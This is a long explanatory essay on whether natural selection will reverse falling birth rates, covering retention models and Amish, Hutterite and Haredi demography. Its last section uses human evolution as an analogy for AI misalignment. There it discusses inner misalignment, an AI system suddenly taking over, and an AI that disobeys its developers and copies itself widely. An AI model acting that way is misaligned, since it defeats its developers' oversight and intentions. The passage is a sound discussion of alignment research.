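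Hanson asks why, if selection can reverse a fall in fertility, it didn't do so in ancient Greece and Rome or during the past few centuries of decline. The ancient cases are weak evidence, because family size was probably much less heritable before couples could easily choose it. The recent decline is harder to dismiss because, by Collins's own account, it began 200 years ago in some populations, which is time for six or seven generations of selection.

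Collins also predicted that birth rates should recover first among wealthier families, because they started having fewer children before poorer ones and selection has had longer to work on them. This prediction can separate selection from other causes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do find that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They think the richest countries may eventually have the highest fertility in the world, though they expect even the highest rates to be below replacement. But the gap between rich and poor is closing because birth rates among the poor are falling.

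## Adding upbringing and culture to the projection

Collins and Page's equation links one generation's family size to the next only through inheritance from parents. But people also get ideas about how many children to have, and when, from friends, teachers, colleagues and television. If enough children from large families follow those examples, birth rates can stay low even though large families contribute more than their share of each generation.

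### Learning from people other than parents

If a habit of having small families passed only from parents to children, it would lose ground in each generation, much as a gene for small families would. But a teacher with one child can influence hundreds of pupils. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models of this process, and in most of them, learning from peers and from elders other than parents allows small families to spread.

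Suppose half the women in a generation have three children and half have one. Three quarters of the next generation then come from large families. If everyone copied their parents, the share of women who have three children would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. For the share to stay at 50 per cent, influences from outside the family would have to lead a third of the children from large families to have small ones. If the two groups averaged 2.2 and 1.8 children instead, one in eleven would be enough. Social influence can also change family size within a few years, while selection changes it only as each new generation grows up.

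It is less obvious why the outside influence should favour small families. The anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd offer competition for status as one explanation. Most people can become parents, but very few can run a company, and those who put off having children to compete for such positions become prominent. People who copy their careers will tend to have small families too, whether or not they intend to. Colleran points out that models of this kind usually assume that high-status people have fewer children, without explaining why. That assumption may not remain true, since among Estonian men born since the 1950s, graduates have more children than men with little schooling.

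Another explanation is that relatives may be slightly more inclined than friends or colleagues to encourage people to have children, and this encouragement weakens when people leave home to study or work and hear less from their relatives. In a model by Kendal and colleagues that Colleran describes, a preference for small families can spread despite strong natural selection against it if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm. A related model by Fogarty and colleagues predicts that new norms will not lower birth rates where people have little chance to learn from their peers, as in a closed community.

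Parents still influence how many children people have, though apparently not because growing up in a large family makes people want one. Kolk tested this with Swedish registers, using families in which the youngest children were twins, so that the older children had an extra sibling by chance. The extra sibling had no clear effect on how many children the older ones later had. Parents must therefore pass on something else, such as preferences, social position or genes.

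The link between parents' and children's family sizes can also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries have found that the link held steady or grew stronger.

### Those who resist a small-family lifestyle

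Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what happens when a new lifestyle of having few children spreads through a population. People who are open to it, 80 per cent of the population at the start, adopt it when they see others living that way. The rest resist it and go on having large families. Children usually inherit their parents' openness or resistance, through genes or upbringing.

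As an illustration, suppose everyone had 2.5 children before the new lifestyle arrived, people who adopt it have 1.5, and children always take after their parents.

| Generations after the lifestyle spreads | Share who resist it | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.70 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.91 |
| 3 | 54% | 2.04 |
| 4 | 66% | 2.16 |

The first of Kolk and colleagues' two models has a single low-fertility lifestyle. In this model, fertility immediately falls from 2.5 to 1.7, then takes about 120 years to climb back above replacement. Eventually almost everyone is descended from people who resisted the lifestyle.

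In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing, and someone who resisted one may be open to another, so low fertility can last indefinitely. For example, a family that was not drawn to long education might have a daughter who moves to a big city for work and marries at 38.

The illustration also shows how many people the new lifestyles have to win over. Let c be the share of resisters' children who adopt a new lifestyle in each generation. Resisters have 2.5 children each, of whom 2.5 × (1 − c) remain resisters. Once the mix of the population stops changing, everyone's numbers must grow or shrink at the same rate as the resisters', so average family size settles at

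2.5 × (1 − c)

If c is 0.16, the average is 2.1. Fertility therefore stays at replacement if only about one in six of the resisters' children adopt new lifestyles, and below replacement if more do. If more than 40 per cent do, the resisters die out and the average stays at 1.5.

For fertility to stay low, then, new people must keep adopting low-fertility lifestyles, but not very many. Lifestyles are hard to count, so there is no good way to tell whether new ones will keep appearing fast enough. Two centuries of falling birth rates suggest that plenty have appeared so far.

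### The retention condition

Arenberg and colleagues showed that a population can shrink for ever without any new lifestyles, because children of large families can adopt a low-fertility lifestyle that already exists. Their model counts only women and sorts them into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. It has four quantities:

- F is the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and f the number a low-fertility woman has. A value of 1 is replacement level, so one daughter corresponds to about 2.1 children.
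- p is retention in the high-fertility type, the share of its daughters who stay in it as adults.
- q is retention in the low-fertility type.

If H and L are the numbers of women of each type, the next generation is

H(next) = pF × H + (1 − q)f × L
L(next) = (1 − p)F × H + qf × L

In the simplest case nobody moves into the high-fertility type, so q is 1 and the last term of the first line disappears. Each high-fertility woman is then replaced by pF others like her, and the type shrinks if

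p × F < 1

Since the low-fertility type can't sustain itself either, the whole population shrinks. A group with a high birth rate can lose many of its children and still maintain its numbers, but a group only slightly above replacement must keep nearly all of its own.

| Daughters per woman | Children per woman | Retention needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 83% |
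| 1.5 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 33% |

Allowing movement in both directions makes the condition more complicated. In the example that Arenberg and colleagues give, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. Retention is 80 per cent in the high-fertility type and 75 per cent in the low-fertility type. Whatever mix the population starts with, it approaches one in which about 75.5 per cent of women are high-fertility. Out of 1,000 women:

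1. The 755 high-fertility women have 906 daughters. Of these, 725 stay in the type and 181 leave it.
2. The 245 low-fertility women have 81 daughters. Of these, 61 stay and 20 become high-fertility.
3. The next generation has 745 high-fertility women and 242 low-fertility women, 987 in all.

The mix is the same as before, but the population is 1.3 per cent smaller, and it will shrink by another 1.3 per cent in every later generation. This happens even though daughters clearly take after their mothers and one type has fertility well above replacement. A survey of this population would show the positive correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes that other researchers have taken as a sign of future growth.

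The example disproves the claim that inheritance guarantees growth, but the outlook for birth rates in it is much less bleak than it first appears. Women in the population average 2.07 children, and a decline of 1.3 per cent per generation would take about 1,600 years to halve it. If the population started with equal numbers of the two types, its fertility would rise from 1.6, the current US rate, to 1.94 after one generation and 2.04 after two, then level off just short of replacement. Changes in the mix of families would therefore bring about most of the recovery that Collins and Page hoped for.

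The decline also depends on women of the low-fertility type having very few children. They average 0.33 daughters, or about 0.7 children, slightly below South Korea's record low. With the same retention rates, the population would grow if they averaged more than 0.44 daughters, or about 0.9 children. If they averaged 1.7 children, the population would grow by almost 7 per cent per generation, because many of their daughters would join the high-fertility type.

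### Are high-fertility groups staying above replacement?

Retention makes no difference if the high-fertility groups fall below replacement. Arenberg and colleagues looked for signs of this in surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. They compared how many children women had by age 30, across cohorts born from the early 1950s to the late 1980s. The number fell in 46 of the 48 countries.

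They then divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion (Muslim or not), education (some or none), and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Fertility fell in all 16, including those where it had been highest. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20 per cent lower for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious.

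Counting children at age 30 could make later births look like fewer births. The researchers found the same decline at older ages in the earlier cohorts, so postponement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that most of these countries were still moving from large families to small ones, a phase in which Collins and Page also expected fertility to fall. The surveys are strong evidence that large-family customs give way as schooling and contraception spread and incomes rise, but they don't show how far fertility will fall.

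### How much large families have raised birth rates

The surveys can also show how much inheritance of every kind has raised fertility so far. *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl 2020) used data on 966,498 women in 40 developing countries who had listed both their own children and their siblings.

A mother with three surviving daughters has three chances of appearing in the next generation's average, while a mother with one daughter has only one chance. Vogl removed this advantage by counting each woman as one divided by the number of surviving daughters in her family, including herself. The difference between the ordinary average and the reweighted one is the effect of the changing mix of families. If the relationship is a straight line, it equals

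β × (variance / mean)

where β is the number of extra children a woman has for each extra sibling, and the variance and mean describe family size in her mother's generation. The formula has the same form as the breeder's equation, but β includes upbringing and social position as well as genes.

In countries with a total fertility rate above about 4, the effect was close to zero. Where the rate was below 3, the lowest in the sample, the effect raised fertility by 4 per cent on average, and by 6 to 10 per cent in the strongest cases. A country where women averaged 2.5 children would have averaged 2.4 without it. That gain of 0.1 children in a generation is a third of what Collins and Page's equation adds, and much smaller than the fall in fertility over the same period.

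Vogl traces the change largely to education. Among Bolivian women born between 1945 and 1954, those with more siblings had more schooling, because better-off parents had been having larger families. Schooling then led these women to have fewer children, so the families that had grown fastest in one generation no longer did so in the next. The changing mix of families lowered fertility by about 3 per cent, although that estimate could be due to chance. Among women born between 1975 and 1983, each extra sibling instead went with 0.4 years less schooling, and the changing mix raised fertility by about 6 per cent.

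In Bolivia, the same family background predicted more children in one generation and fewer in the next, so projecting selection through a period of social change calls for caution. But the effect on birth rates grew as fertility fell, so it may be larger than 4 per cent in countries with lower fertility than any in the sample.

### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody in this debate denies that people from large families tend to have more children themselves, or that this raises the next generation's average family size above what it would otherwise be. Collins and Page accept that the environment can lower fertility faster than inheritance raises it. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group that has enough children and loses few enough members could still appear and bring back population growth. They disagree about what to expect if nothing unusual happens.

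Spears and Geruso, two members of Arenberg's team, have since argued in a book, *After the Spike* (2025), that decline would last. They count 26 countries where women's completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 since 1950, and it has not returned to a level that would keep the population stable in any of them. This is good evidence against a quick, automatic recovery. It is weaker evidence against a slow genetic one, because few of these countries have had more than a generation or two of selection at low fertility. Even if selection had added 0.1 children per generation, nearly all of them would still be below replacement.

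In the book's main projection, the world settles at 1.6 children per couple and the population falls from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years, or ten generations. If selection added even 0.05 children per generation, fertility would reach 2.1 by the end of that period, unless something else kept pushing it down. A constant birth rate therefore depends on assumptions about the future environment as much as Collins and Page's steady rise does. Even if fertility does recover, Spears and Geruso calculate that each decade of delay makes the eventual stable population 8 per cent smaller, so a delay of 90 years would cut it by more than half.

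A blog post, *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), makes a different objection to their earlier work. Groups such as "rural Muslims in southern India" contain people with very different inherited desires for children. Those with the strongest desire could be becoming more common within every group while the group's average fertility falls for other reasons. The post's author admits that the idea could fail. For example, if biology can push people from no children to one but no further, selection could not restore replacement fertility by itself. In Spears and Geruso's illustration, 19 per cent of a population averaging 1.6 children have none. If all of them had one, the average would rise only to 1.8.

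Arenberg and colleagues note that fixed retention doesn't fit standard genetics, and they also found long-term decline in other versions of the model, including one with two sexes. But a single retention rate can't capture a difference between genes and customs. When a woman leaves a high-fertility community, she gives up its customs but keeps her genes. If those genes also lead her to have more children than her new neighbours, her departure spreads them through the wider population. If they raised fertility only by making her comfortable in a strict community, they lose their advantage when she leaves.

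To forecast a rebound from high-fertility groups, researchers therefore need to know the groups' current birth rates, how fast those rates are falling, what share of children stay, how many outsiders join, and how many children those who leave have compared with similar people who grew up elsewhere.

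## Testing the projection on the Amish, Hutterites and Haredim

Three religious groups have had very large families in modern countries for long enough to provide much of the data such a forecast needs. The Amish and the Hutterites descend from the Anabaptists, a Protestant movement of sixteenth-century Europe, and nearly all live in rural North America. The Amish run farms and small businesses and travel by horse and buggy, while the Hutterites live in colonies and share property. The Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews, and this section covers those in Israel.

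### How Hutterite families shrank

The Hutterites were once demographers' benchmark for how many children women have when nobody limits births. Ciganda and Todd (2023), in *Modeling the Age Pattern of Fertility*, used records of 161 Hutterite marriages that lasted at least until the wife turned 50. On average, these women, born between 1860 and 1914, married at 20.4 and had 10.76 children.

The Hutterite birth rate began to fall in the 1960s and was down to 4.8 children per woman by 1990, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Later marriage was part of the reason. *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing 1980) compared 1971 census data on Hutterites in Alberta with a survey of Hutterites across North America from about 20 years earlier.

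| | 1950 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Births per 1,000 people | 45.9 | 38.4 |
| Births minus deaths per 1,000 people | 41.5 | about 35.5 |
| Women's average age at marriage | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| Women over 30 who had never married | 5.4% | 14.8% |

The delay in marriage was too short to explain most of the decline. Hutterite wives used to have a child about every two years, so marrying three years later would mean one or two fewer children, not six. Sato (1994) reached the same conclusion in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, using the church records of one of the three main Hutterite branches. Family size fell sharply starting with women born in 1931–35, mainly because wives had fewer children after age 30.

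Sato left the cause open, but contraception is a good candidate. Couples who have as many children as they want and then stop would produce this pattern, and the women born in 1931–35 turned 30 just as the contraceptive pill became available. Hutterite teaching opposed birth control, so if this explanation is right, many couples ignored that teaching.

The cost of land may have given the Hutterites a reason to have fewer children. When a colony approaches 150 people, about half of them leave to start a new one, for which the community must buy land and put up buildings. At the 1950 growth rate, a colony would double in 17 years, so it would have had to pay for a new colony every 17 years. Steven Nolt, who directed the recent Hutterite census, suggests that housing matters too, because colonies build to a standard plan and a family can't just add a room. A summary on the website Amish America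 mentions an apparent connection between falling Hutterite birth rates and the pace at which new colonies form. But falling birth rates could be slowing the formation of colonies, since colonies with fewer babies take longer to fill up.

The Hutterites show that a small-family habit can spread inside a closed group. Retention was 98 per cent into the 1970s, after birth rates had started to fall, so the departure of people with an inherited tendency towards large families can't explain the decline. The decline was also too fast for any other kind of genetic change.

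The Hutterites also provide a test of extrapolation. A survey by Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found about 8,500 of them in 1950. If they had kept growing by 4.15 per cent a year, there would have been about 170,000 by 2024. A directory from that year lists 58,392, in 544 colonies.

The Hutterites are now growing slowly. The number of colonies rose by only 12.6 per cent between 2009 and 2024, and at that rate it would take 87 years to double. If the population grew at the same rate and 87 per cent of children stayed, women would average only about three children. This estimate is rough because nobody counted the Hutterites in 2009 and colonies vary in size.

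### Amish growth and the stricter congregations

*Amish Population Profile 2026* (Young Center, Elizabethtown College, 2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. It attributes the growth to families averaging five or more children and a retention rate of at least 85 per cent. Very few outsiders join.

The Young Center says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but growth since 2017 implies a doubling time of 22 years, and growth in the latest year, 2.5 per cent, implies 28 years. The latest figure may partly reflect how the centre estimates the population, since the number of congregations rose by 5.5 per cent in the same year. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes that the estimate for Holmes County, Ohio, one of the two largest settlements, fell slightly even though the settlement gained ten congregations.

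*Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimated Amish birth rates in two independent ways. The first used 71 directories published by Amish communities, covering 54,731 households. The second used a large government survey that doesn't record religion but does record who speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish homes. Both methods gave just over six children per woman for the first two decades of this century. An earlier study had found about six for women born in the 1950s, so Amish fertility seems to have changed little while Hutterite fertility fell sharply.

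With six children per woman, 85 per cent retention and 30-year generations, the population would double every 23 years, close to the actual rate since 2017. If only 75 per cent stayed, doubling would take 27 years. Scholars of the Amish generally think retention has risen since the mid-twentieth century, when communities began to open their own schools. Higher retention would have sped up growth without any change in family size.

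Fertility varies between congregations around the average of six. Many stricter ones restrict telephones, so Stone and colleagues treated Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without a phone as the most traditional group. Their unweighted survey counts give about 7.7 children per woman in this group, compared with 6.2 for all speakers of the dialect. The 7.7 figure is much less certain because it is based on only 1,619 women.

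Stone and colleagues also looked for signs of birth control in the ages at which wives had children. Births within marriage fall more steeply with the wife's age when couples stop after reaching a certain number of children than when they don't use birth control. An index called *m* measures this difference. It is near 0 where nobody limits births and between 1 and 4 where couples stop deliberately. On farms without phones, *m* was close to 0. In the wider samples it was slightly higher, which suggests that some couples in less strict congregations limit their families.

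Fertility in less strict congregations could therefore be starting to fall, as it did among the Hutterites. Among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, fertility rose in the late 2000s and then fell until 2020–21. But among people without phones who speak German dialects, it ended the period higher than it began. If most children raised in the strict congregations also stay in them, these congregations will make up a growing share of the Amish and hold up average Amish fertility, much like those who resist a new lifestyle in Kolk and colleagues' model.

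The definition of "Amish" also affects the forecast. The Young Center counts only groups that use horses and buggies. Amish America describes new factions in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some much more progressive than others. If one of these factions adopted cars, the Center would stop counting its members, even if couples still had six children each.

### The Haredim in a modern state

There is no official definition of a Haredi, so estimates of their number differ. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, identify Haredim from government records, using information such as where people live and which schools they attend. They estimate that there were 1.31 million at the end of 2025, or 12.9 per cent of Israelis. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give 1.45 million, or 14.3 per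 cent, up from 750,000 in 2009.

Haredi birth rates have risen as well as fallen. Of the three main streams, the Litvak and Hasidic come from Eastern Europe and the Sephardic from North Africa and the Middle East. Regev and Miletzky give the following averages for each stream.

| Children per woman | 1955 | Peak around 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Hasidic | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
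| Sephardic | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| All Haredim | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Family size among Litvak women doubled in 45 years, far too fast for selection to explain. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to the "society of learners", a way of life in which men devote themselves to religious study, and to the growing religious and social value of a large family. The very large families of today's Haredim are therefore partly a product of the late twentieth century, and a population that adopted them within two generations could also give them up.

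Haredi fertility has fallen since, though not steadily. Official figures show a drop from 7.5 to 6.5 children per woman in the five years to 2010, according to The Forward's *In Israel, Haredi and Muslim Women Are Having Fewer Children*. Cahaner and Malach still give 6.5 for 2021–23. The early drop followed cuts in child allowances, which Regev and Miletzky consider one possible cause, along with housing costs and women's move into more demanding jobs.

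It is unclear how far the decline will go. The Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, forecasts in its *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) that Haredi completed fertility will fall to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s. That is lower than the 5.0 assumed in the lowest of Regev and Miletzky's four scenarios. The forecast is based on births to women in their twenties, and Haredim are marrying later. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds who are married fell from 46 per cent in 2014 to about 35 per cent in 2024. If women make up for the delayed births in their thirties, the Taub Center's figure will be too low.

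Leaving slows the growth of the Haredim only a little. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave and that 1.5 per cent of other young Jews join. The net loss reduces yearly growth from 3.85 to 3.45 per cent, which lengthens the doubling time from 18 years to 20.

State support may matter more. About 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 87 per cent of other Jewish men, because many study religious texts full time. Between 2013 and 2023 the number of students in religious academies rose by 83 per cent, to 169,366. Cahaner and Malach think increased state funding was the likely reason, and that it also ended a long rise in men's employment. The share of women with jobs kept rising, from about half in the early 2000s to 81 per cent. Haredi women have combined paid work with having more than six children each on average, but a third of Haredi families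 are poor.

This arrangement becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* estimates that if Haredi education and work don't change, the average household's net payment to the state will be about a quarter lower by 2050. Haredim already make up 23.5 per cent of young people due for military service, and the institute expects this share to reach 40 per cent by 2050. Most Haredi men are exempt in practice. The institute recommends making state support depend on military service, work and teaching a core curriculum. High Haredi fertility could therefore lead to political changes that make large families harder to afford.

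Housing is already a strain for the Haredim. Young couples traditionally buy a home around the time they marry, with their parents' help, but the share of households who own their home fell from 69 to 66 per cent in 2022–23. The Haredim are also less isolated than they were. The share of adults who use the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in 2024, which gives them more contact with people who have small families. Their fertility hasn't collapsed as a result so far.

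### From 400,000 to 10 million

A group of 400,000, slightly smaller than the Amish, must grow 25-fold to reach 10 million. The number of doublings this takes is

log₂(25) = 4.64

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the number of years.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Years to reach 10 million | Population after 93 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% | 93 | 10 million |
| 28 years (Amish, latest year) | 2.5% | 130 | 4 million |
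| 35 years | 2.0% | 163 | 2.5 million |
| 87 years (Hutterite colonies since 2009) | 0.8% | 406 | 0.8 million |

Slowing from a 20-year to a 35-year doubling time delays the date by 70 years and doesn't require a dramatic change in behaviour. With 85 per cent retention and 30-year generations, a group needs about 7 children per woman to double every 20 years and about 4.5 to double every 35. Hutterite fertility has already fallen below 4.5, and the Taub Center expects Haredi fertility to do so within 15 years.

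Projections of the Haredi population have already proved unstable. Jewish News' *Charedim and Arabs set to dominate Israel population* reports that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics predicted in 2012 that there would be 4.5 million Haredim in 2059, then raised the figure to almost 5.3 million. Hayadan's *Israel's population forecast until 2065* reports the bureau's later forecast that the Haredi share of the population would rise from 11 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent, or about 6.4 million people, in 2065. The bureau warned that this forecast ignored movement between the Haredim and other Jews.

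Regev and Miletzky now expect only 18 to 23 per cent in 2065. The higher figure assumes that fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, so falling birth rates are not the main reason for the gap between the two forecasts. They also start from a smaller population and allow for people who leave. Their highest scenario, with 6.2 children per woman, gives 1.3 million more Haredim in 2065 than their lowest, with 5.0. That difference is as large as today's Haredi population.

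Extrapolating a group's growth usually fails because the growth changes the conditions that made it possible. A small group can buy farmland from its neighbours, sell to them and draw on the taxes they pay. These advantages shrink as the group becomes a larger part of the country. Amish families are already leaving Lancaster County because land is expensive, though so far they have found land elsewhere. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the past year and closed none.

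Even very fast growth would take a long time to affect national birth rates much. The Amish make up about one in 800 Americans, so they raise the US fertility rate by only about 0.005 children. If there were 10 million of them in a country of 340 million, still having six children each while everyone else had 1.6, they would raise the rate by 0.13.

### Will the religious inherit the earth?

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict religious groups will gradually displace secular people and religious moderates. The strict groups have more children and keep most of them in the faith, while secular populations have too few children to replace themselves and depend on people leaving religion.

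The argument is strong for strict groups. In Regev and Miletzky's lowest scenario, the Haredi share of Israel's population still rises from 13 to 18 per cent by 2065. A minority of that size can have great political influence, though it is far from a majority. The Amish have also kept growing for decades without the state support that Haredi scholars receive.

The argument is much weaker for religious people in general. Religious Americans still have more children, but their birth rates have fallen about as fast as other Americans'. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Larger families did not make up for the people who left religion or never took it up.

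Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, also show how a fertility advantage can shrink. They have long been the largest religious group in Utah, where the total fertility rate fell from about 2.6 in 2008 to 1.8 in 2023. The US rate fell too, but by less, so Utah's lead narrowed from about 0.5 children per woman to 0.2. Utah's figures are an imperfect guide to Latter-day Saints because many people of other backgrounds have moved there, but they suggest that a church's members can start having fewer children even while it still praises large families.

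Unlike most Amish, Latter-day Saints attend ordinary universities and work alongside people of other backgrounds. Separation probably helps to keep birth rates high, as the models of cultural learning predict. But the Hutterites were at least as separate as the Amish, and their birth rate still halved. Kaufmann's forecast therefore depends on whether the strict groups of the future resemble the Amish or the Hutterites, which can't be determined from the number of children born today.

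### Genes that travel with religion

Genes can spread along with a custom of having large families, as in the red-hair example. The economist Robert Rowthorn modelled this for religion in *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011). In his model, culture alone determines how many children people have, but a genetic variant makes its carriers more likely to be religious. The variant spreads because religious people have more children, an effect Rowthorn calls cultural hitch-hiking.

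In a simplified version, suppose 60 per cent of carriers are religious, compared with 40 per cent of non-carriers, and religious people have 2.4 children while others have 1.6. Carriers then average 2.08 children and non-carriers 1.92, an advantage of about 8 per cent. If a tenth of the population starts with the variant, it takes about 27 generations, or 800 years, for half to carry it. The average number of children rises only from 1.94 to 2.00 in that time.

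In Rowthorn's model the variant eventually predominates even if many people leave religion, provided that religious people mostly marry each other and go on having more children than everyone else. The projection is weakest on the second condition. If the gap in the example narrowed to 2.1 children against 1.9, the same spread would take 110 generations. Many more variants might influence religiosity, which would allow a larger total effect, but they would all lose their advantage if religious people stopped having larger families.

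### Does leaving sort people genetically?

People who leave a strict community may differ genetically from those who stay. If inherited temperament makes some people more willing to conform, then in every generation the community will lose some of the genetic variants that encourage independence. The remaining members' children should then be slightly more inclined to stay.

Suppose the inclination to stay follows a bell curve, and the least inclined 15 per cent leave. Those who stay average 0.27 standard deviations above the mean for everyone born in the group. If the inclination has a heritability of 0.3, the next generation starts 0.08 standard deviations higher, and retention rises from 85 to 87 per cent. After five generations it reaches about 92 per cent. Where 98 per cent stay, as among the Hutterites before the 1980s, too few people leave for much sorting to occur.

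A rise in Amish retention would fit this process, but it would fit the opening of Amish schools or a wider choice of work within the community equally well. Hutterite retention has fallen. Nolt says it is now below 98 per cent, though still high. Changes in the environment evidently outweighed any sorting that had taken place.

Sorting people by their willingness to stay is also different from sorting them by their desire for children. Murphy cites a study of Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, in which a couple's number of children correlated at only 0.09 with the wife's number of siblings and 0.07 with the husband's. Inheritance explained little of the difference in family size in that community. However, the couples didn't use birth control, so an inherited desire for children would have had little chance to affect how many they had.

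Researchers could look for sorting by comparing the DNA of people who left with that of siblings who stayed. Comparing siblings is especially important in these groups because they descend from few founders and differ genetically from their neighbours for reasons unrelated to leaving. Researchers would also need to count the leavers' children. If people who grew up Amish have larger families than similar neighbours even after they leave, something they inherited or learned is still raising their fertility. Genes would become a more plausible explanation if the leavers' own children, who grew up outside, also had larger families.

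## Judging whether continued selection makes humans a case of successful alignment

Falling birth rates also matter to a debate about artificial intelligence. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, rather than writing its goals by hand. A system could score well throughout training while pursuing something its developers never wanted, and researchers who worry about this often cite human evolution as a precedent. Some critics reply that natural selection is already correcting the mismatch in humans.

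### The argument from evolution

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares defended the comparison in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022). He and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to it in *A lot of people want kids* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online material for their 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument has four steps.

1. Throughout human ancestry, selection favoured genes whose carriers left more copies of them.
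2. The resulting minds want food, sex, status and children. None of these is the same as genetic fitness.
3. In past conditions, people who pursued these proxies also spread their genes. Contraception and wealth now let people have most of the proxies without the descendants.
4. Training could likewise produce an AI that pursues something that merely went with high scores. The difference might show only when the system gained new options. This is inner misalignment.

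Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why the second step is unsurprising. A brain can't aim at genetic fitness unless it can work out how its actions affect reproduction, and people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. If women did aim at fitness, he suggests, they would look after their grandchildren until too ill to help and then kill themselves.

Low birth rates are weaker evidence for the third step than they seem, because fitness is relative. The reproductive opportunities people turn down are better evidence. Sperm banks have to pay donors. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children, yet few men want to copy him. Soares asks whether his readers would trade their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism better at finding safe places with plenty of food, a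 trade that someone who cared only about fitness would accept.

### Should we judge individuals or the species?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans, judging by the number of copies of human genes. He says humans score more than 10,000 times as high on this measure as a typical great ape species. In his view, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and nobody has found the ruins of a dinosaur or elephant civilisation that ended this way.

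Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals have no children. In many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and selection works by trying out many variations. He also thinks a mind that calculated its genetic fitness before every action would do badly, because a brain has too little computing power. He therefore considers a collection of good proxies the best design available.

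The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to others, even if this harms the species and reduces its numbers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more children than non-carriers, but makes life harder for everyone as it spreads. Non-carriers have 2.4 children when the gene is rare and 1.8 when it is almost universal. Carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it, at which point they have 1.89 children each and the population is shrinking.

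This objection is right about how selection works, which is why selection gradients use relative fitness. Cannell replies that species also compete, and that a gene that harms its species may fail in the long run. Selection between species occurs, but it is much slower and can't explain most of the design of the human brain.

Cannell's main point doesn't depend on this dispute, however. He asks whether the outcome has been a disaster by any reasonable biological measure, and so far it hasn't been. The lack of ruins adds little to his case, because we would also expect to find none if no earlier species had developed technology.

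The two continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre points out that technology gives people more power whatever they want, and that a larger population was a side effect, so we should judge what people want by what they do once they have that power. Fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer, and the UN expects world population to peak this century. Cannell considers such forecasts irrelevant because he wants to judge only by what has already happened. TekhneMakre answers that people's stated intentions are also part of the record.

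Cannell draws a hopeful lesson for AI from the success of the human species. He argues that if there are many partly aligned AI systems, their different errors should largely cancel out. He accepts that this fails if one system suddenly takes over, a case he compares to a medieval person who gains magical powers and remakes the world. He estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that human genes would still do well in that scenario, and calls the same odds for AI a high risk of doom.

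His lesson also fails if many systems share the same error. Contraception, schooling and higher incomes lowered birth rates in most of the world within a few generations, despite the differences between people. Yudkowsky and Soares see another problem with relying on variety. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, calls the wide variation in human values a bad sign from an engineer's point of view, because engineers need repeatable results.

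### Can selection mean more than the spread of genes?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has suggested that humans are doing well by a broader standard. In the widest sense, natural selection favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, whether a gene, an idea or a rock. Humanity might spread to other galaxies, which would be an extraordinary success by that standard. A reader of dynomight's essay similarly argues that although people now have fewer children, they dominate the planet and avoid many hazards that used to kill them.

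Human survival is a poor test of alignment because survival helps with almost any goal. An AI that disobeyed its developers, copied itself widely and lasted for a billion years would pass. Human survival does show that old motives can still work in new surroundings, since people with the drives of Stone Age foragers have learned to make vaccines and spacecraft.

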